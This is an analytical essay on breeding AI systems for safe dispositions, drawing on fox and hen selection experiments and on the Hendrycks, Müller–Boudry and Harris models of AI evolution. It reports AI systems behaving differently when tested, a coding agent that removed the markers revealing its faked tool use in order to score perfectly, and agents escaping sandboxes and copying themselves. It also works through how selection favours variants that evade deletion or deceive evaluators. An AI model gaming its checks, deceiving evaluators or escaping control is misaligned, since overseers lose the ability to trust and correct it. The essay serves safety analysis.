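The easiest way to use an evolved program is to take its output and leave the program behind. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolves programs that search for mathematical constructions. People check and keep only the constructions, so it doesn't matter whether the search programs are readable, reliable or full of leftover code. Ray made a similar point when he wrote that alligators can't be domesticated but people can still ranch them for their hides.

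### Is behavior enough?

Ray's example of the guard dog shows that people often trust things they can't inspect. But people have lived with dogs for thousands of years, so an owner who watches a puppy for a few weeks only has to learn what this one is like. An evolved program may be the first of its kind, in which case all the evidence about it has to come from tests.

Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a program works, because a flawed program can pass them by luck. Copying a flawed program makes the consequences worse, because all the copies will make the same mistake on the same input, whereas a thousand guard dogs will make different mistakes at different times.

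An organism taken straight from Ray's reserve comes from a lineage that has never faced the harvester's test, so it can't have evolved to behave differently during that test, as Ofria's organisms did. Harvesting from the wild loses this advantage in step 4, when breeders start choosing parents by how well they do on the test.

Checking behavior alone is therefore reasonable if the program will run in conditions like those of the tests, people will notice its mistakes, and a mistake will do little damage before they can correct it. A program that suggests search terms or sorts photographs meets these requirements. So does Google's scheduling rule, since a poor ranking only wastes some capacity. In such cases, the guard-dog argument holds even for a program that nobody can read.

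Judging an evolved program only by its performance fails for a program that controls an aircraft's brakes, where the first serious mistake may be fatal, and for one that attackers can probe for the rare input on which it fails. It is also weak for software that has to run unattended for years, because the tests are always shorter than that. Thompson's circuit shows how partial knowledge of a mechanism can help. He and his colleague never fully worked out how the circuit measured time, but they established that it returns to a fixed state every time the input signal is high. It is therefore very unlikely to drift into new behavior after months of correct operation, which no practical performance test could have shown.

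Ray's distinction between fuzzy and precise tasks has not held up as well. Some of the most trustworthy evolved programs of 2025 and 2026 do exact calculations. They are trustworthy because a computer can check every result or prove the method correct. Accounting software would be a poor choice for a different reason. A sum is easy to check, but someone has to specify which transactions belong in it, including the unusual ones.

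## Selecting AI systems for safe behaviour

Under Ray's plan, breeders would select against unruly behaviour before anyone used a digital organism. AI developers could similarly make many variants of a system, test each one for a disposition such as honesty or restraint, and build the next generation from those that did best. People turned wolves into dogs in roughly this way. But the best experiments on selecting for a disposition used foxes and hens, and most writing on breeding AI systems for safety consists of mathematical models or arguments by analogy.

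### Foxes and hens

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The team started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it, once a month from the age of one month until six or seven months. Only the tamest foxes became parents, usually no more than 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females. The team did not train the foxes and limited their time with people, so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect inheritance.

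By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, as dogs do. The team put them in a new "elite" class, which made up 18 percent of the pups in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent of the foxes by the time Trut wrote. The institute also bred a second line for aggression, and those foxes became more aggressive. Trut also reported floppy ears and spotted coats that nobody had selected for, but critics have pointed out that the founding foxes came from farm stock in which some of these traits already existed.

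Belyaev's test worked because a fox that bites a hand during a test will probably bite hands at other times too, since it can't tell that it is being tested. In the terms used earlier for Ofria's organisms, the correlation between test and use was close to 1. Many language models can distinguish tests from real use, so the same procedure might produce models that behave safely only during tests.

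When a trait harms others, selecting the best individuals can lower the group's total output, as the hens show. Suppose an aggressive hen would lay 6 eggs a week alone but reduces each cage-mate's laying by a quarter of an egg, while a peaceful hen lays 5 and doesn't affect the others. In any mixed cage, each aggressive hen lays 1.25 more eggs a week than each peaceful one, so a breeder who picks the best layers picks the aggressive birds. Yet a cage of nine aggressive hens lays only 36 eggs a week, compared with 45 for nine peaceful ones.

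William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, therefore selected whole cages of hens. He housed the daughters of each rooster together and kept or rejected each family as a group. *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996) reports that annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the third. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living twice as long, since the rate of laying rose only from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred days.

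Deaths fell so much within one generation that a good year may have contributed. Muir couldn't use his unselected hens to check this because he kept them in single cages. However, his line also had far fewer deaths in later side-by-side comparisons.

AI developers could copy this method quite directly. They often run many copies of one model together, and these copies are much more closely related to each other than Muir's hens were. If developers scored a model by what a team of its copies achieved, a model whose copies sabotaged one another would score badly. But the score would only include harm within the team. Muir's hens could only peck their cagemates, while AI agents can also harm people outside their team, and a team that cooperated to mislead its users could score very well.

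### Raising agents in closed worlds

Jake Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, has proposed a way to keep models from recognizing tests. In *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022), he suggests raising AI agents inside closed simulations whose inhabitants know nothing of computers or the outside world, and so have little reason to suspect that they are being tested. Developers would watch how the agents treat one another, keep the designs that produce altruistic agents, and repeat the process with improved designs.

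Ignorance of being tested would not be enough on its own. Ofria's organisms knew nothing about tests either, yet they evolved to behave differently in one because copying fast elsewhere brought them more descendants. Cannell's agents would have no descendants outside the simulation, so selection would not favor hiding a trait inside it. That seems an advantage of the proposal, but selection would also have no effect on tendencies that appear only outside the simulation.

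An agent from a world without computers would also have to learn about our world before it could do useful work, and by then it would know that people build and test AI systems. No test inside the simulation could show whether it would stay altruistic after learning this. Cannell's scheme is still a proposal, and today's language models couldn't be used in it without new training, because they learn from text that is full of references to computers.

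The experiment described earlier, which tried to evolve coding agents that don't fake their use of tools, was a small attempt to breed AI agents for honesty. The agent with the perfect score had removed the markers that revealed fakes. Unlike Belyaev's foxes, AI agents can alter the measurements used to select them, so breeders have to protect those measurements as well as choose them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

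In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that evolution will probably make AI systems less safe. Because companies and armed forces compete, they will hand more and more work to whichever AIs give them an advantage. If deceiving people and gaining power help AIs spread, later AIs will tend to do both, even if no developer wanted them to.

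Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, extend this argument in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). They use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish a *breeder* scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control, as it did in Tierra.

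*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, includes among the main claims that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Escape wouldn't require superhuman intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the behavior of mammals with no intelligence at all.

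How worrying this is depends on how many copies an escaped program makes and how many of them people delete. Suppose each program makes 50 copies of itself, and people find and delete 99 percent of them. Each program then leaves an average of half a surviving copy, so its line dies out. But a variant whose copies evade deletion 3 percent of the time leaves an average of 1.5 surviving copies and spreads. Imperfect control can therefore stop the first escapes, but each escape creates another chance for a variant that is better at evading deletion to arise.

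The comparison with bacteria also leaves out the main reason livestock stay in their fields, which is that staying helps them reproduce. A cow that stays gets food, protection and a chance to breed, whereas bacteria in a patient on antibiotics can leave descendants only by surviving the drug. Selection likewise favours obedience in AI systems that developers copy for their useful work, as long as obedience leads to more copies than escape would.

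Müller and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI systems will not stay in that position, because people breed them for intelligence. Milk yield has little to do with a cow's ability to control her own reproduction, but they argue that intelligence makes a system better at deceiving people and evading control, so breeding for it reduces the breeder's control. This is an example of the correlated response described earlier. For example, if capability and controllability each have an inherited variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5, and relative fitness rises by 0.4 per unit of capability, controllability falls by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in each generation.

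According to the same formula, a breeder can hold controllability steady by also rewarding it, with a slope of 0.2. In this example, capability then grows by 0.3 per generation instead of 0.4, which is a quarter slower. A single careful breeder might accept slower progress, but several rival breeders might not, for the reasons Hendrycks gives in his argument about competition.

The covariance of −0.5 is invented, however. Researchers would have to measure the real one for a particular family of systems, and its sign is not obvious. Sheepdogs are clever, but their breeders have selected for responsiveness to commands along with skill. A more capable AI system might likewise understand instructions better and follow them more reliably, but it might also be harder to stop when it didn't follow them.

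### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, had already answered Hendrycks. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Selection by intelligent agents with foresight, which they compare to domestication, is less Darwinian than selection in the wild. Developers can select for docility, obedience and non-aggression, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason to assume that even a ruthless market would favor selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be very dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

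In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that selection is a better reason to worry about selfish AI than the more popular argument from instrumental convergence, which is that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself because survival helps with almost any goal. Boudry thinks this argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, whereas natural selection is known to produce selfish creatures.

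His definition of domestication depends on who controls reproduction, and that control can be partial. An essay on Human Progress gives the example of house cats, which are only partly domesticated because most of them roam freely. It also notes that people bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals. Controlling breeding therefore produces gentle animals only if the breeders want them. An army that bred AI systems for combat might fully control their reproduction and still produce dangerous ones.

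Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues in the same journal in July 2026. He accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said they "overstated" how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding under full human control can go wrong, because as AI systems become more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their behavior, or phenotype, and tests of behavior can miss rare catastrophic failures.

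Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that dog breeders also judged only behavior and appearance for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. This is true, but Müller and colleagues have the better argument here, because dog breeders mostly dealt with failures that were fairly common and did limited damage. A breeder notices a dog that bites and stops breeding from it. An AI system that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has a 99.9 percent chance of passing a thousand tests, and if its copies then perform a billion tasks, they will fail about a thousand times.

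The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a language model's falsehoods only look like deception, because fooling people after release has no effect on the model's future copies. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive either, but its genes spread if the pattern fools predators. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover everything that happens before or between releases. Developers use test results and users' reactions to decide which models to keep and build on. If misleading answers improve either, they affect which models have successors.

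As evidence that the danger is near, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. A reader of Boudry's essay objected that the boundary between domesticated and feral had already collapsed when OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face. But an escape that ends when someone shuts the agents down is not enough for an ecosystem scenario, which also requires escaped systems to reproduce with inherited differences that affect how many descendants they leave.

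Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model, not just the model, has acquired enough capacity to evolve.

Müller and colleagues and Boudry disagree less in practice than their exchange suggests. Müller and colleagues want human control of AI reproduction to be centralized and complete. Boudry objects to their use of the precautionary principle, because bans can also do harm by blocking useful technology, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and colleagues accept that catastrophe is less likely while people keep the kind of control a breeder has.

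### When AIs design their successors

Unlike dog breeders, who control which animals mate, AI developers may come close to letting the systems they select design their own successors. In Harris's model, AIs design their successors, and people control fitness by deciding how much computing power each design gets. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so Harris replaces small random mutations with an endless tree of programs. Each program has branches to the successors it might design, each with a probability that people don't control, and evolution never returns to an earlier point.

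Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If each program designs one successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness falls in every generation. A program's own fitness doesn't reliably predict the success of its lineage. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 and all its descendants have 2, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 3. After four generations A has 32 descendants and B has 27, but after five A has 64 and B has 81. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a lineage its *lineage exponent*, which here is 2 for A and 3 for B.

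To guarantee that fitness rises in the long run, Harris adds a condition called *η-locking*. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can produce only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest level that programs can reach from the starting point. Programs with noticeably lower fitness shrink to a negligible share of the population.

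For example, let the highest reachable fitness be 10 and η be one tenth. Suppose a program with a fitness of 9.8 has appeared.

1. Its locked copies multiply by 9.8 in every generation.
2. Locked copies with a fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5, and so do unlocked programs in that range.
3. An unlocked program with a fitness above 9.5 can have up to 10 offspring, but at least a tenth of them are locked copies that join the top group. That leaves at most 9 outside it.
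4. Everything outside the top group therefore grows by at most 9.5 per generation, and its size relative to the top group falls at least tenfold about every 74 generations.

The same argument works for any level below 10. It also counts against hopes of endless improvement, since nearly the whole population eventually consists of locked copies that can't design anything new.

The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can be so successful that its offspring outnumber everything that came before, and most of those offspring may be failures. Bad programs can then repeatedly make up a large share of the population, even though average fitness keeps reaching new highs.

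Harris also shows that if the average usefulness of programs depends smoothly on their fitness and stays within limits, the population's expected usefulness approaches that of the fittest programs. The outcome is therefore good only if the fittest programs are useful. The result does not apply if a single program can cause unlimited harm, because even a tiny share of such programs can outweigh the benefits of the rest.

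### Usefulness and deception together

Harris then supposes that people judge the AIs and that deceiving the judges raises an AI's fitness. Each AI's fitness is the sum of the contributions from two features, its capability and its deception strategy. These features vary independently, so a deceptive AI is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor.

Suppose capability can contribute up to 6 to fitness and deception up to 4. Any reachable level of one can occur with any reachable level of the other, so the highest total is 10. With locking and the upper limit, average fitness approaches 10. Once it reaches 9.9, deception must contribute at least 3.9 on average, because capability can't contribute more than 6. By the same reasoning, capability must contribute at least 5.9 on average. Both average contributions therefore approach their maximums as average fitness approaches 10.

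This happens however small the reward for deception is, but a small reward makes it slow. If capability contributes up to 9.9 and deception only 0.1, the most deceptive AIs gain 1 percent per generation on equally capable honest ones. They need about 230 generations to gain tenfold, which would take almost 60 years at four generations a year, or less than eight months at one a day.

The theorem also has a more hopeful reading than Harris gives it. The proof doesn't require the second feature to be deceptive. The population ends up with whichever strategy the evaluators reward most, and that could be honesty. If they catch deception often enough, and withhold enough computing power when they do, every deceptive strategy might be rewarded less than honesty. But this has to be true of even the most successful deception the AIs can reach, so catching clumsy lies is not enough.

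As another remedy, Harris tentatively recommends basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgment. This would remove the direct reward for fooling human judges but, as he acknowledges, it would not stop programs from exploiting the score in other ways.

Objective criteria look like a weaker remedy in light of the experiments described earlier. Ofria's organisms got past a fully automatic test, and the coding agent that removed its markers was deceiving a program rather than a person. Such criteria may therefore lead AIs to deceive programs instead of people, without reducing how much they deceive. The criteria are most convincing where a computer can prove the result correct, as with AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication.

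The dispositions that this breeding is supposed to produce are also the hardest to select for using objective criteria. A benchmark can measure whether a program is fast or a proof is valid, but someone still has to judge whether an answer was candid or an action showed restraint. Belyaev's team relied on people to judge how a fox behaved. Without such judgments, developers would mostly select for capability, and the AIs' dispositions would be by-products.

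Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or combine their code. They also can't change how they design successors in response to what people do, so the model leaves out an AI that learns its evaluators' habits and designs its successors to suit them. The assumption that capability and deception are independent is also doubtful. A more capable AI can probably deceive more skillfully, which would make the two rise together faster. But if deception took effort away from the task, maximum capability and maximum deception might never occur in the same program.

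The model also assumes that people control computing power, so it describes a breeder scenario in the dispute over domestication. It shows that a breeder can fully control reproduction and still select for deception.

### Faster search, wrong target

Harris's theorem doesn't give a speed for AI evolution. In a theoretical paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare how quickly three kinds of evolution respond to a change in the environment.

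In the model, every individual chooses one of two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions lets individuals reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. In the main example, one action's probability of success rises permanently from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behavior, and the rest follow the old one.

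- In *Darwinian* evolution, inherited behavior stays fixed, so the population improves only as the rare lineage spreads.
- In *Lamarckian* evolution, the others also learn. They close a tenth of the gap to the best behavior in each generation and pass on what they have learned.
- In *agent-directed* evolution, they first generate variants of their behavior, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best one, and learning then improves it further. The agent decides how many variants to try.

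The table shows how many generations each process needs, on average, to reduce the growth lost through outdated behavior.

| Lost growth remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |

The order depends partly on the settings. In this example, learning is certain to beat selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8 percent of the gap per generation. The model also favors agent-directed search because every variant in it moves in the right direction, whereas many real edits by language models make a program worse. Darwinian evolution has no mutation in the model and must wait for an initially very rare lineage to spread. The figures illustrate how the mechanisms differ, but they don't predict how fast AI systems will evolve.

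If the evaluator has the wrong target, search and learning bring the agents to it as quickly as they would have brought them to the right one. Trying more variants gets them there sooner, and their measured performance keeps improving, but their lineage's real growth always stays lower than it would have been with the right target.

Natural selection can still correct the population, because in this model it depends on results in the real environment and not on the evaluator. The lineage with the right behavior eventually outgrows the one with the wrong behavior, but this takes longer the closer the wrong target is to the right one. If the best behavior is 60 percent and the evaluator's target is 55 percent, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that a correct lineage starting at one in 10,000 needs about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. It would need about 110 generations against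 a lineage that stayed at 40 percent.

This correction offers little reassurance about AI safety because it works only if some lineage already behaves correctly and if bad real-world results reduce a system's number of descendants. For AI systems, the second condition usually means that people have noticed the harm and stopped copying the system. Lo and Zhao therefore call for independent evaluation before developers keep or deploy an improvement, and for people to retain the ability to reject it.
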